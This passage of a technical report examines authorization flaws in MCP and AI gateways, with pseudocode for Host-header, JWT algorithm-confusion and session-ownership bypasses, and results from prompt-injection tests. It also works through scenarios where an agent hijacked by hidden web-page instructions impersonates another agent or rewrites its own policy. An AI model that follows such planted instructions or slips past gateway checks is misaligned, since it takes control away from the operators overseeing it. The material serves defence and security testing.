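GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) traces the flaw to two parts of LiteLLM that worked out the address separately. The authentication layer took it from a full web address that Starlette, a web library used by LiteLLM, had rebuilt with the help of the Host header. The router, which selects the function to run, didn't rely on that rebuilt address. In outline:

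```text
open:    path_checked = path in the address rebuilt from the Host header
         path_served  = path that the router uses
         apply the access rules for path_checked
         run the function at path_served

closed:  path = path that the router uses
         apply the access rules for path
         run the function at path
```

Callers set the Host header, so they could make the two paths differ. The authentication layer might then apply the rules for a public page while the router ran a management function. PraisonAI's call server had a related flaw because it read its own address from the same header.

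According to the project's advisory, most deployments are not affected. Any server in front of LiteLLM blocks the attack if it validates or normalizes the Host header. Examples include a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, a load balancer that routes traffic by host name, and a reverse proxy with a list of permitted names. Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service are also unaffected. GitLab's entry rates the flaw 10 out of 10, but that score is for a gateway with no such protection.

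The advisory gives no figures to support "most", and it would be risky to assume that any reverse proxy is enough. A proxy doesn't help if it forwards whatever Host header it receives, or if an attacker on the internal network can connect to LiteLLM's port directly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) therefore lists restricting network access to that port as an alternative. Version 1.84.0 fixes the flaw without configuration changes.

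Attackers have probably used a closely related flaw. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and concluded, with high confidence, that the attackers had exploited the exposed gateway itself. It considers the evidence consistent with a combination of two flaws:

- CVE-2026-42271 allows a caller with a valid key to run commands through a function meant for testing MCP servers.
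- CVE-2026-48710, a fault in Starlette's handling of the Host header, can make that function reachable without a key.

The Starlette fault appears to be part of the problem that CVE-2026-49468 describes in LiteLLM, because LiteLLM's authentication layer relied on the address that Starlette rebuilt. Microsoft does not attribute the break-in to CVE-2026-59822, so this case isn't evidence that anyone exploited the MCP fallback.

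Once inside, the attackers' program read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. It searched them for the master key, the model providers' keys and the login details for LiteLLM's database. It then used the database login to copy the tables that hold model settings and virtual keys. The attackers also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and added an SSH key so they could return.

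Microsoft advises operators to treat an AI gateway as one of their most sensitive secret stores and to keep provider keys in a dedicated secret manager instead of environment variables. It also recommends replacing every credential associated with a compromised gateway. As with OpenClaw's January fixes, a patch alone would leave the stolen keys working, and here it would also leave in place the SSH key that lets the attackers back onto the machine.

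## The MCP authorization rules: signed tokens in place of declared names

A signed token carries the caller's name, as an identity header does, but the name comes from a server that the gateway trusts. OAuth, the standard behind the MCP rules, calls this the authorization server. The server authenticates a person or program and issues a token, which the caller attaches to its requests.

### How a gateway checks a token

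Suppose docs-bot, the agent that edits help pages in the earlier example, asks for a token at 14:00. It receives a JSON Web Token with three parts: a header, the contents and a signature. Decoded, the first two look like this:

```text
header:     alg   = RS256                              algorithm
contents:   iss   = https://login.example.com          issuer
            sub   = docs-bot                           subject
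            aud   = https://gateway.example.com/mcp    audience
            exp   = 1791382500                         expiry (14:15 UTC)
            scope = help:edit                          permissions
```

The encoding hides nothing, so anyone who holds the token can read it. When docs-bot presents it, the gateway works through six checks:

1. The algorithm in the header must be on the gateway's own list of permitted algorithms.
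2. The signature must match the header and contents. The gateway tests this with the public key of login.example.com.
3. The issuer must be one that the operator has approved.
4. The audience must be the gateway's own address, because a token for another server proves nothing here.
5. The expiry time must still be in the future.
6. The scope must cover the call that docs-bot is making.

If one of the first five checks fails, the token is invalid and the gateway returns a 401. If the token passes those checks but lacks the required scope, the gateway returns a 403. Programs often read the issuer before checking the signature, to find out which key to use. That is safe as long as the program chooses among keys the operator has already approved and doesn't fetch one from an address given in the token.

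Suppose docs-bot reads the web page with the hidden instructions and tries to impersonate deploy-bot. It decodes its token, changes the subject to "deploy-bot" and encodes it again. The contents look normal, but the authorization server computed the signature from the original text, so the second check fails. The gateway refuses the request before looking up any permissions. To produce a matching signature, docs-bot would need the private key of login.example.com.

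Checking tokens helps only if the policy engine then uses the verified subject. A gateway that checks a token but then looks up permissions under the name in an X-Forwarded-User header is no safer than one that uses no tokens.

### Shared secrets and public keys

RS256, the algorithm in the example, uses two keys. The authorization server signs with a private key, and everyone else verifies with a public key that can't produce signatures. HS256, a common alternative, uses one secret for both signing and verifying. The verifier recomputes the signature with that secret and compares it to the one on the token, so anyone who can verify a token can also forge one.

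The choice between a shared secret and a public key makes little difference when one gateway issues and checks its own tokens, but it matters a great deal when a company gives the same secret to a dozen MCP servers. Someone who breaks into the least protected server, perhaps the calendar server, can forge a token for deploy-bot that all the others accept. If the servers had only the public key, the intruder couldn't use it to forge tokens.

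Kodathala chose a shared secret for aiAuthZ, the authorization gateway discussed at the end of this section, because it is faster and simpler to manage. He acknowledges that the gateway holds every user's key, so it could have produced any signature in its own log. The operator can therefore use the log to confirm that a user sent a message, but not to prove it to an outsider who distrusts the operator.

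### What the MCP specification requires

The current MCP specification, released on July 28, 2026, is the protocol's fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The specification's chapter *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that offer it over HTTP "should" follow the chapter, which in such standards means they may make exceptions for good reason. Servers that run as local programs and communicate through standard input and output (stdio) should instead take their credentials from the program's environment. Clients and servers may also agree on their own methods, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

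MCP leaves the default to whoever builds the server, so a server that admits everyone can comply fully with the specification. The open servers that Zhou and colleagues counted could also be compliant.

For those who adopt the rules, most of them fail closed. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user asks for a document from the company's file store, an MCP server the assistant has never used:

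1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses with a 401 and includes the address of a document about itself.
2. That document lists the authorization servers the file store trusts, so the assistant doesn't have to guess where to go.
3. The assistant requests a token from one of them and names the file store in a field called `resource`. The user signs in and approves.
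4. The authorization server issues a token with the file store as its audience.
5. The assistant repeats its request with the token, and the file store checks it.

The assistant has to send the token with every request and must never put it in a web address, where it could end up in logs and browser histories. If it later tries to delete a file with a token that only permits reading, the file store should refuse with a 403 error that names the missing scope. The assistant can then ask the user to grant it.

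The `resource` field binds the token to one server. Without it, a company's authorization server might issue tokens that every internal service accepts, and a malicious service could use any token it received to access the other services. Dissanayaka, an architect at the identity company WSO2, calls this audience confusion the most common exploit in production, though the article gives no count of cases.

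Binding works only if the authorization server supports it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Clients must send the field either way, and an MCP server must reject any token that doesn't list it as the audience, unless it can establish in some other way that the token was meant for it. If the authorization server ignores the field, a correctly written MCP server may refuse everyone, and a developer under pressure to get it working could be tempted to remove the audience check.

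Setting up the check takes little configuration. The operator supplies the identity provider's address, the audience and the scopes, according to Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server*. Apollo's server uses stdio by default and doesn't run authentication over it. If the operator adds authentication settings without switching to HTTP, the server won't start, so nobody relies on settings that have no effect.

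### Why a server may not pass the token on

A gateway is an MCP server to the agents in front of it and a client to the servers behind it. The specification requires an MCP server to accept only tokens issued for itself and to obtain a separate token for any service it calls. The gateway therefore may not forward the agent's token to the calendar server and rely on that server's access check, although doing so would be convenient.

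The example token's audience is the gateway, so if the gateway forwards it, the calendar server, or anyone who has broken into that server, can use it to act as docs-bot at the gateway until 14:15. If docs-bot instead brings a token issued for the calendar server, the gateway has to admit a caller whose token it can't properly check, which is roughly what LiteLLM does for servers set to use OAuth.

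The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding tokens makes logs misleading, because the calendar server would record docs-bot as the sender of a request that the gateway sent. The gateway may also be unable to tell its own clients apart, since it can't always read tokens issued by another service.

A drawback of using a separate token is that if the gateway signs in to the calendar server as itself, the server can no longer identify the user behind the request. OAuth has a procedure for this called token exchange, which according to Kodathala can record both the agent and the user in the new token. It works only if the authorization server supports it.

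A gateway that acts on users' behalf can still be exploited even if it uses a separate token. Suppose a gateway uses one fixed OAuth identity with an outside provider, and a cookie in Alice's browser records that she has already approved the gateway. An attacker registers a new client with the gateway and sends Alice a link. When she opens it, the cookie causes the provider to skip its consent screen, and the attacker's client gets access that Alice never approved. Model Context Protocol's guidance therefore requires such gateways to ask the user to approve each client before sending the user to the provider.

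### What changed between the two versions

The rules on audience and forwarding predate the July release and appear in nearly the same words in the November 25, 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes the July release's six authorization changes as clarifications of an existing scheme. This is closer to the texts than Dissanayaka's account, which presents the July version as the one that turned these lessons into firm requirements.

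| Rule | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Optional | Optional |
| Server checks that the token is meant for it | Required | Required |
| Forwarding the client's token | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Client checks which authorization server replied | Not required | Required if the reply names one |
| Protocol sessions | Available, with a session number in a header | Removed |
| Client's name and version | Sent when a session starts | Sent with each request |

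The rule in the fourth row guards against a malicious authorization server that tricks a client into handing over a sign-in code issued by an honest server. The reply to a sign-in can include the name of the server that sent it, and the client compares this name with the server it meant to use. If the server announced that it would include its name but the reply doesn't contain one, the client must reject the reply. If the server made no such announcement and the name is missing, the client proceeds.

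That last case deliberately fails open because many older authorization servers don't send the name. A later version of the specification is expected to require servers to send it. The specification is stricter about PKCE, which makes a stolen sign-in code useless to anyone but the client that requested it. If an authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

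Many installations will keep using the older version for some time. Developers using the official TypeScript toolkit have to opt in to the new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

### The name a client gives itself

The field in the last row of the table, `clientInfo`, looks like an identity header. Under the new version, each request should include this field, which gives the name and version of the client program. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the protocol no longer has an opening handshake in which the client and server identify themselves, so each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it.

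The field for a client's name and version is optional, and nobody verifies it. The Model Context Protocol overview describes it as self-reported and meant for display, logging and debugging, and says it should not be used for security decisions or to change how a server behaves. The same page also lists "client identity" among the things every request supplies, which could easily mislead a developer who read only that line. A gateway that gave extra permissions to requests from "deploy-bot 2.1" would repeat MCPHub's mistake with a newer field. It wouldn't strictly break the rules, though, because the wording is "should not" rather than "must not".

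Under the specification, identity comes from the verified token, but the token may identify an agent less precisely than an operator expects. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that the program hosting the agents holds the credential, so two hundred agents inside one host share one client identity. If docs-bot and deploy-bot both run inside the same assistant and use its token, the gateway can't tell them apart, even after checking the signature. An operator who wants different rules for each has to give each its own credential.

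Tigera, which sells security software, also warns against treating scopes as a complete policy. A scope can give a reporting agent access to the finance tools, but the gateway's own rules still have to stop it from transferring money.

### Stolen tokens and short lives

A valid signature shows that the authorization server issued the token, but not who is presenting it. Suppose a program writes docs-bot's token to a log file at 14:05, and the token expires at 14:15. Anyone who finds it before then can act as docs-bot, and the requests will look legitimate. An ordinary API key with no expiry would work until somebody noticed the leak and revoked it.

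Fifteen minutes is still plenty of time for an automated scanner like the one that probed PraisonAI. A short token lifetime mainly protects against thieves who find a token in an old log or backup, and less against someone watching the traffic live.

The specification recommends short-lived access tokens without naming a duration. To spare users from signing in again every fifteen minutes, say, the client often keeps a refresh token, which it trades for new access tokens. A thief who steals the refresh token can also keep getting new access tokens, so the authorization server must replace the refresh token at each use for clients that can't keep a secret of their own, such as desktop programs. Frequent renewal also means that every agent loses access within minutes if the authorization server goes down.

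### Secrets and algorithms the attacker can choose

The six checks can't stop forged tokens if an attacker knows the signing secret. Yoda Digital acknowledges this problem in Ordinaut, its system in which agents create and run tasks. *Authentication*, an undated page of the Ordinaut documentation, opens with a warning that the system isn't secure for production use. If the operator sets no signing secret, Ordinaut uses one written into its source code, and anyone who knows it can forge tokens for any agent. Ordinaut's "admin" scope covers every operation.

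Signing tokens with a published secret creates the same problem as LiteLLM's sk-1234 key, but it is harder to spot. An operator who sees sk-1234 in a configuration file may recognize it as a sample, whereas tokens signed with a published secret look like any others, and the gateway logs each one as successfully verified.

A strong signing secret alone wouldn't fix Ordinaut. According to the same page, the system authenticates agents by ID without a password, so anyone who knows an agent's ID can impersonate it. The signature protects the ID from tampering, but the system never checks that the ID belongs to the agent using it. The developers deserve credit for putting both faults at the top of the page, but the warning helps only operators who read it.

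Algorithm confusion gives a similar result without a known secret. The header of a token states which algorithm to use, and the header comes from the caller. Early JWT libraries often did as it asked:

```text
open:    algorithm = the one in the token's header
         verify(token, key, algorithm)

closed:  if the header's algorithm is not on the gateway's list: refuse(request)
         verify(token, the key kept for that algorithm)
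```

The open version can fail in two ways. The JWT standard includes an algorithm called "none" for tokens with no signature, so a library that accepts it will accept any token. The subtler failure confuses the two kinds of signature described earlier. A gateway set up for RS256 holds the issuer's public key. If a token's header specifies HS256 instead, a library that doesn't check the algorithm will use that public key as the shared secret, and anyone who obtains the public key can sign tokens the gateway will accept. The gateway prevents both failures by checking the algorithm first and never using one key for two algorithms.

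### Session numbers without owners

A gateway can verify a token correctly and then act on something else in the request. In protocol versions before July 2026, a server could keep a session open for a client and identify the session by a number. The client sent that number back in the Mcp-Session-Id header or, with an older kind of connection, in the URL.

The official Python toolkit, the MCP Python SDK, looked up sessions by this number alone. Checkmarx's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* describes the flaw, CVE-2026-52869, which affects versions before 1.27.2. In outline:

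```text
open:    caller  = verify(token)
         session = sessions[session_number]
         deliver the message to session

closed:  caller  = verify(token)
         session = sessions[session_number]
         if session.owner is not caller: refuse(request)
         deliver the message to session
```

Suppose deploy-bot has an open session and docs-bot has learned the session number. Docs-bot sends a message with its own valid token and deploy-bot's session number. The server verifies the token, finds the session and delivers the message as part of deploy-bot's work. Both bots have authenticated, but the server never checks that the token and the session belong to the same bot.

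The flaw has a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, lower than many of those above, because the attacker needs both a valid token and someone else's session number. Well-made session numbers are too long to guess, but they can appear in logs, and in the older arrangement they were part of the web address. Developers build their own servers on the toolkit, so an operator may have to check which toolkit version a server contains to know whether it is affected. Anthropic says the MCP toolkits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, but that total covers several languages and includes automated builds, so it can't be used to estimate how many servers had the flaw.

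Agentgateway, an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, had a related fault before version 1.4.0. In *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, Guan (2026) set up one route that denied all traffic to a sensitive server and another that allowed all traffic to an ordinary server. The deny policy didn't stop a client from opening a session on the first route, and the client could then present that session's ID on the second. The gateway applied the second route's permissive rules but sent the call over the existing connection to the sensitive server. Version 1.4.0 records which server each session belongs to and rejects mismatches.

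The July specification removes protocol sessions and so removes both faults for servers that support only the new version. Servers still need to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, so they now issue an identifier, called a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. A developer who looks up the cart by its handle alone will recreate the flaw. The project's security guidance states that holding a handle must never count as authentication, and recommends storing each cart under both the handle and the user's ID, with the ID taken from the verified token.

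### Tokens tied to their holder

The MCP rules use bearer tokens. Two common methods make a stolen token far less useful by requiring the caller to also prove possession of a private key that is never sent with the token.

With mutual TLS, both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does. The token contains a fingerprint of the caller's certificate. The gateway checks that the fingerprint matches and that the caller holds the certificate's private key, so someone who steals only the token fails the check.

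With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the caller signs a statement for each request that gives the address, the method and the time. The token identifies the key the caller must sign with. Because the proof is in the request rather than the connection, it can pass through intermediate servers.

Google uses both for agents on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* states that the protections are on by default for agents under its Agent Gateway, which is still in preview. When someone deploys an agent, the platform gives it an identity, a certificate and a token tied to that certificate. The rest goes as follows:

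1. The agent connects to Agent Gateway by mutual TLS, and Google's access service checks that the token belongs to the certificate.
2. The gateway checks whether the agent may use the resource it wants.
3. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the service behind it can't see the agent's certificate. The gateway therefore obtains a DPoP proof and sends it along.
4. The access service checks that this proof and an earlier one, made when the agent received its identity, came from the same private key. If they did, the agent gets access.

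In standard DPoP, the caller signs the proof itself. In the steps Google describes, the gateway requests the proof, which is signed with a key that the platform manages. The proof shows that the agent's key was used, but the resource relies on the gateway to request proofs only for calls the agent made. A compromised gateway might be able to request proofs for other calls, although the documentation doesn't discuss that case.

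Google says stolen tokens are useless outside the environment they were issued for. That follows from the design if the private key stays secret, but Google's page includes no test results. The page describes the DPoP step only for Google Cloud's own interfaces, so the same protection may not extend to an outside MCP server. The design also doesn't protect against an agent hijacked by hidden instructions, because that agent still has its own key and runs in its intended environment.

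The enforcement is on by default, but operators can turn it off with one environment variable. Google gives the example of agents that need to share tokens.

### aiAuthZ: a signature on every message

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, goes further by signing each message a user sends. The gateway runs on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent can't rewrite the policy.

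The user's program computes a signature from the user's ID, the session's ID, a fingerprint of the message, the time, and a random number used only once. The gateway checks that the message is at most 300 seconds old, that the signature matches, and that it hasn't seen the random number before, so someone who captures a message can't send it again. The gateway assigns each session to the sender of its first verified message and rejects messages in that session from anyone else. The Python toolkit lacked this check.

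Every tool call must then cite the latest verified message. The gateway applies the permissions of that message's sender, regardless of what the agent has read since. If a web page contains "the owner has approved this", the gateway ignores the text because it is unsigned.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times, and counted a scenario as an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Among the 14 models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through.

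That result is weaker than it sounds, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the test treated the caller as a non-owner, so the gateway was bound to refuse. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the value lies in getting the same outcome with every model.

A comparison on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents under attack, says more about identity:

| Design | Cases blocked |
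|---|---|
| aiAuthZ: verified sender and rules on arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five cases that the second design missed, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. A gateway that can't tell the two apart has to allow the action for both or forbid it for both. This supports the claim that correct rules need a correct name. But Kodathala tested simplified versions of the two rival designs, which he wrote himself, and delegation tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine, so their result of zero doesn't show how well they work in practice. The figures also count calls the policy would refuse if they were made. When Kodathala ran the nine cases on six models, three of the cases produced no dangerous call.

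Kodathala tested the gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, where identity checks contributed nothing. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it used its list of known payees to do so. Identity checks could not catch these calls because the hidden instructions reached the agent during the real user's session, so the sender was genuine. Neither model had let an attack succeed even without a defense. On one of them, the gateway lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 60% to 40%, a drop of only a few tasks, since each condition had 20 attack pairs.

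Docs-bot's case falls between these two. If the employee who started it may only edit help pages, aiAuthZ refuses the release. If that employee may also release software, the call is a permitted one from a verified user, so the gateway allows it unless a rule on the arguments blocks it.

Kodathala measured decision times of at most 0.03 milliseconds. That figure includes the gateway's own work but apparently not the network trip to the separate machine.

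The protection against replayed messages also depends on how the operator installs the gateway. A gateway on a single machine can keep the list of used random numbers in its own memory. If an operator runs several copies for reliability without giving them a shared list, one copy will accept a replayed message that another has already accepted. The failed check would not appear in the gateway's log.

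## Obot and LiteLLM: roles that were configured but not enforced

Many gateways use role-based access control (RBAC) to decide what an authenticated caller may do. Permissions belong to roles, and each caller has a role. At the hosting company Render, for example, admins can delete their team but developers can't (Moore, 2024, *How Render Enforces Access Controls with Go Generics*). An administrator who adds an employee or an agent chooses a role instead of going through every permission.

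Products divide the roles differently. IBM's *RBAC Configuration* lists admin, maintainer and viewer for its MCP gateway, while Obot's *User Roles* lists five, from Owner down to Basic User. A small gateway might use these four:

| Action | Viewer | Agent | Operator | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call tools | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approve calls | No | No | Yes | Yes |
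| Change policy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read secrets | No | No | No | Yes |

The operator in this table supervises the agents day to day. Operators approve risky calls but can't make any, so they can't approve their own. PolicyLayer's *Roles* also splits up the administrator's work. Its policy_manager writes the rules but can't access the credentials for the servers behind the gateway.

### What a thief can do with one key

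Suppose the server that builds and tests a company's code has a key with the agent role. The policy allows that key to call only one tool, which posts test results to the team's chat. A malicious package runs during a build and sends the key to an attacker, who tries every action in the table.

The thief can post false test results, which is a nuisance and might help with a later fraud. The gateway refuses everything else, so the thief can't approve a waiting call, add a rule, see the stored credentials or read the logs to learn what other agents do.

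If every program used one shared key, that key would need all of their permissions, including the administrator's. Someone who stole it could copy the stored credentials and use them without the gateway. The company would then have to replace all the credentials and give every program a new key. With roles, if the build server's key were stolen, the company would replace that key and check one caller's log entries.

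Role restrictions work only if the gateway checks the role at every endpoint. Obot and LiteLLM both let administrators configure these restrictions, but both had endpoints that did not enforce them.

### Obot: a hidden server that any user could reach

Obot is an open-source platform through which an organization's employees and agents use MCP servers. Its Basic User role lets people connect to MCP servers, and administrators write access rules to restrict certain servers to certain groups. In May 2026 the project disclosed that the gateway's connection endpoint didn't enforce those rules, so any logged-in user who knew a server's identifier could connect to it and call its tools.

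The advisory, reproduced in full in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42888* (2026), gives the example of a personnel system. An administrator connects it to Obot with a credential that can read and change records, and restricts access to two people in human resources. When another employee signs in, the web interface correctly hides the server. But if that employee sends a request straight to the connection endpoint with the server's identifier, Obot lists the tools and runs the ones the employee calls. Obot runs them with its stored credential, so the employee can reach whatever that credential can reach.

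Obot did have a correct check. When a user signed in to reach a particular server, Obot properly worked out whether the rules allowed it. Another check, which the advisory calls the UI authorizer, then wrongly granted access. The advisory includes no code, but its description suggests that one approval was enough:

```text
open:    allow if the access rules permit the connection
               or the UI authorizer permits it

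closed:  allow only if the access rules permit the connection
```

In the open version, every check that developers add can only widen access. Someone reviewing the access rules alone would have found nothing wrong.

Administrators could easily have missed the flaw too. The obvious test is to sign in as an ordinary user and look for the restricted server, and Obot correctly hid it. The server's identifier gave little protection, because it is part of the address that people enter in their chat programs. An employee who moved out of human resources would probably still have it in their settings.

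GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 and lists it as affecting every version before 0.21.1, which fixes it. The advisory's text gives a score of 9.3, but its ratings for the individual factors produce 9.6. Both scores assume that the restricted servers hold something sensitive. An installation that gives all users access to all servers had no restriction to bypass.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Obot-Platform/Obot package* (2026) summarizes a second Obot flaw, which let an outsider obtain an access token if a logged-in user opened a crafted link. The token carried all of that user's groups, so even correct access rules would have treated the thief as a member of each one. A token limited to the groups that a program needs would have given the thief less access.

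Gateways can also bypass their own rules when they grant permissions. In November, Runlayer (2026), a platform for managing agents and their tools, removed a feature that created an agent from a plugin. The feature had copied the plugin's tools to the new agent without checking them against the policies for the person creating the agent. The release doesn't change existing agents made this way, so administrators have to review those themselves.

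### LiteLLM: a valid key was enough

The cause of CVE-2026-35029 in LiteLLM was simpler. The dashboard changes the gateway's running configuration through an endpoint called /config/update. According to Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, that endpoint didn't check the caller's role. In outline:

```text
open:    caller = check_key(key)
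         change the configuration

closed:  caller = check_key(key)
         if caller.role is not proxy_admin: refuse(request)
         change the configuration
```

Authentication worked, so people without a key still couldn't get in. But according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), a logged-in user could read files on the server, replace the administrator's username and password, and make the gateway run the user's own code. Anyone who could change the configuration therefore effectively had every other permission in the role table. On a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway, the thief with the build server's key could have become an administrator.

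GCVE's *GHSA-53mr-6c8q-9789* (2026) states that there is no configuration workaround for the gap, so operators had to upgrade or block the endpoint by other means.

The same LiteLLM update fixed another way to get around a limited role. Several endpoints returned users' password hashes, the scrambled form in which a server stores passwords, to any authenticated user, and the login page accepted a hash in place of the password. A user with few permissions could therefore have signed in as someone with more, and the gateway would have correctly applied that account's role.

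### Which release fixed it?

The security company Check Point published an analysis of CVE-2026-35029 on October 13, 2026, six months after the fix. The analysis also covered CVE-2026-59823, a flaw that let any user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and collect the model providers' keys. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* cites Check Point as saying that versions before 1.83.9 are vulnerable to both.

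Dholakia and Jaffer and the CVE record both give LiteLLM 1.83.0 as the fixed version for CVE-2026-35029. According to Clubic's *LiteLLM*, that version fixed the missing role check, and version 1.83.9, released on April 17, fixed the redirection flaw. Of these two flaws, an operator running 1.83.5 was exposed only to the redirection flaw.

It is less clear when the fix began. Zenity Labs carried out the whole attack on version 1.74.0 but found that 1.81.0 already blocked it. Either the official range of affected versions is too wide, or some other way of reaching the endpoint remained open until 1.83.0. The answer matters little to operators, who need at least 1.84.0 anyway to fix the LiteLLM flaws described earlier.

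CVE-2026-42271, the command-execution flaw that Microsoft linked to a break-in, also arose because two endpoints did not check the caller's role, according to the project's explanation quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

| Flaw | What a caller with any valid key could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Change the gateway's configuration | 1.83.0 |
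| CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands on the gateway's machine | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Send providers' keys to another server | 1.83.9 |

LiteLLM's developers added the administrator check to one endpoint in version 1.83.0 and to two more in 1.83.7. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three further flaws that together let a low-privilege user become an administrator and then run code on the server.

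Moore explains that such gaps can arise when an engineer forgets a check. For that reason, when Render added roles, its engineers decided against putting a role check beside each existing membership check. Instead, they made functions that act on a project accept only an "authorized project", which only the permission-checking code can create. If an engineer forgets the check, the program doesn't compile. This makes a missing check hard to ship, though an engineer could still check for the wrong permission.

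### Did anyone use the missing role check?

Zenity's decoy LiteLLM servers recorded about 3,900 requests to administrative endpoints from 73 addresses between February and June 2026. About 1,000 of them went to /config/update. The first of those arrived on April 7, one day after the CVE record and about four days after GCVE's date for the project's advisory. In May, some visitors tried the file-reading method that the advisory describes.

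Nearly all the requests carried no key or a well-known default such as sk-1234, and Zenity saw no low-privilege keys in use. This doesn't support Zenity's claim that attackers were abusing the flaw to escalate from low-privilege accounts. Someone who gets in with the default master key is already an administrator, so the missing role check makes no difference. The senders were trying the endpoint that the advisory had publicized, hoping to find a gateway with no real key.

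A decoy is also unlikely to record the attack that the role check should stop, because that attack requires a working low-privilege key. An employee, a hijacked agent or a thief might hold one, but a decoy normally has no such users. CISA has confirmed that attackers exploited CVE-2026-42271, but Help Net Security found no details of how. If they also used the Host header flaw described earlier, they needed no key.

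### MCP Hangar: a repaired endpoint and a misleading role name

MCP Hangar, another gateway for MCP servers, has an endpoint that accepts new policy. Its *Authentication Security Audit* (2026) reports that this endpoint used to trust a "magic internal header", which was supposed to show that a request came from the gateway's own software, as with Kuadrant's hairpin requests. By April 23, 2026, the endpoint required an authenticated caller with the `policy:write` permission, and the gateway recorded each rejected attempt. The project reports that it replayed the old attack and received a 401, but it conducted the audit itself.

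According to the audit, the "agent" role also includes policy:write, because a component named hangar-agent needs it. An AI agent with that role could follow hidden instructions on a web page and send the gateway a new policy. The gateway would accept the policy because the agent had authenticated and had the right permission. If the policy covered the agent's own calls, the agent would have removed its own restrictions.

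But an AI agent doesn't receive the role just by connecting. MCP Hangar's *Authentication & Authorization* describes two ways to assign roles, either in the operator's configuration file or through a request sent with an administrator's key. Its example gives an application the "developer" role, which can call tools but doesn't include policy:write. Hangar-agent seems to be a helper program that delivers policy to the gateway, not an AI agent. On an installation that follows the examples, an AI agent can't change its own rules.

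An operator could still make the mistake by hand, because "agent" is the obvious role to pick for an AI agent. The documentation doesn't warn against this, and "agent" appears in neither that guide's list of built-in roles nor the different list in MCP Hangar's *Auth & RBAC*. A role name such as "policy-sync" would be safer. Hangar-agent's key also needs as much protection as an administrator's, since anyone who steals it can change the policy.

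PolicyLayer makes this mistake harder because only people have roles, and AI clients connect with a separate kind of token. An administrator therefore can't give an AI client the policy_manager role by accident. Solace, another agent platform, has a similar problem with budgets. A caller with permission to update budgets can raise its own spending limit, so Solace's *RBAC Reference* warns administrators not to add that permission to custom roles.

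MCP Hangar's roles also depend on authentication, which is off by default, although the gateway refuses to start in some unsafe configurations (covered in a later section). The two pages give different defaults for whether the gateway admits anonymous callers once authentication is on. Both sample configurations set `allow_anonymous` to false, and operators should do the same.

### Testing for refusals

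Infosecurity Magazine quotes Check Point's advice to "confirm that users with limited roles are actually limited". An operator can do this with one key for each role and a list of every endpoint, preferably taken from the running program, since documentation can leave some out. The operator uses each key to send the calls that the gateway should refuse for that role, which are 11 of the 20 combinations in the four-role table above.

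The tester has to send these calls directly, because a dashboard may hide a server that the endpoint still serves, as Obot's did. The cases above suggest five to start with:

1. A read-only key tries to change a harmless setting. This would have exposed CVE-2026-35029.
2. A logged-in user outside the permitted group connects to a restricted server by its identifier. This would have exposed the Obot flaw.
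3. A caller with no credential sends the header that marks internal requests. This would have exposed MCP Hangar's old policy endpoint.
4. An AI agent's own key tries to change the policy. This catches an operator who chose the wrong role.
5. An agent calls a tool that a rule is supposed to deny it. This catches permissions that are too broad. Solace's *Enabling Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* warns that its agent_user role covers every tool, so a restriction on a single tool may appear to have no effect.

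A refusal is useful evidence only if the role caused it. If the tester misspells the address or leaves out a field, the gateway may return an error that looks like a pass. The tester should send the same request with an administrator's key and check that it succeeds, ideally on a copy of the gateway, since a successful call may change the configuration or delete something. New versions add endpoints, so the operator needs to update the list and repeat the tests after each upgrade.

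## DefenseClaw and agentgateway: what happens when the policy check fails

Even when a gateway's roles and rules are correct, the program that evaluates the rules may crash, return something unreadable or receive a request it can't evaluate. The surrounding code then has to allow or refuse the call without a decision. (LiteLLM's MCP endpoint had a different fault, because its key check finished but the code discarded the result.) Cisco's DefenseClaw and the open-source agentgateway both let some calls through when the policy check fails, and both document this behavior.

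### DefenseClaw: no answer, or an unreadable one

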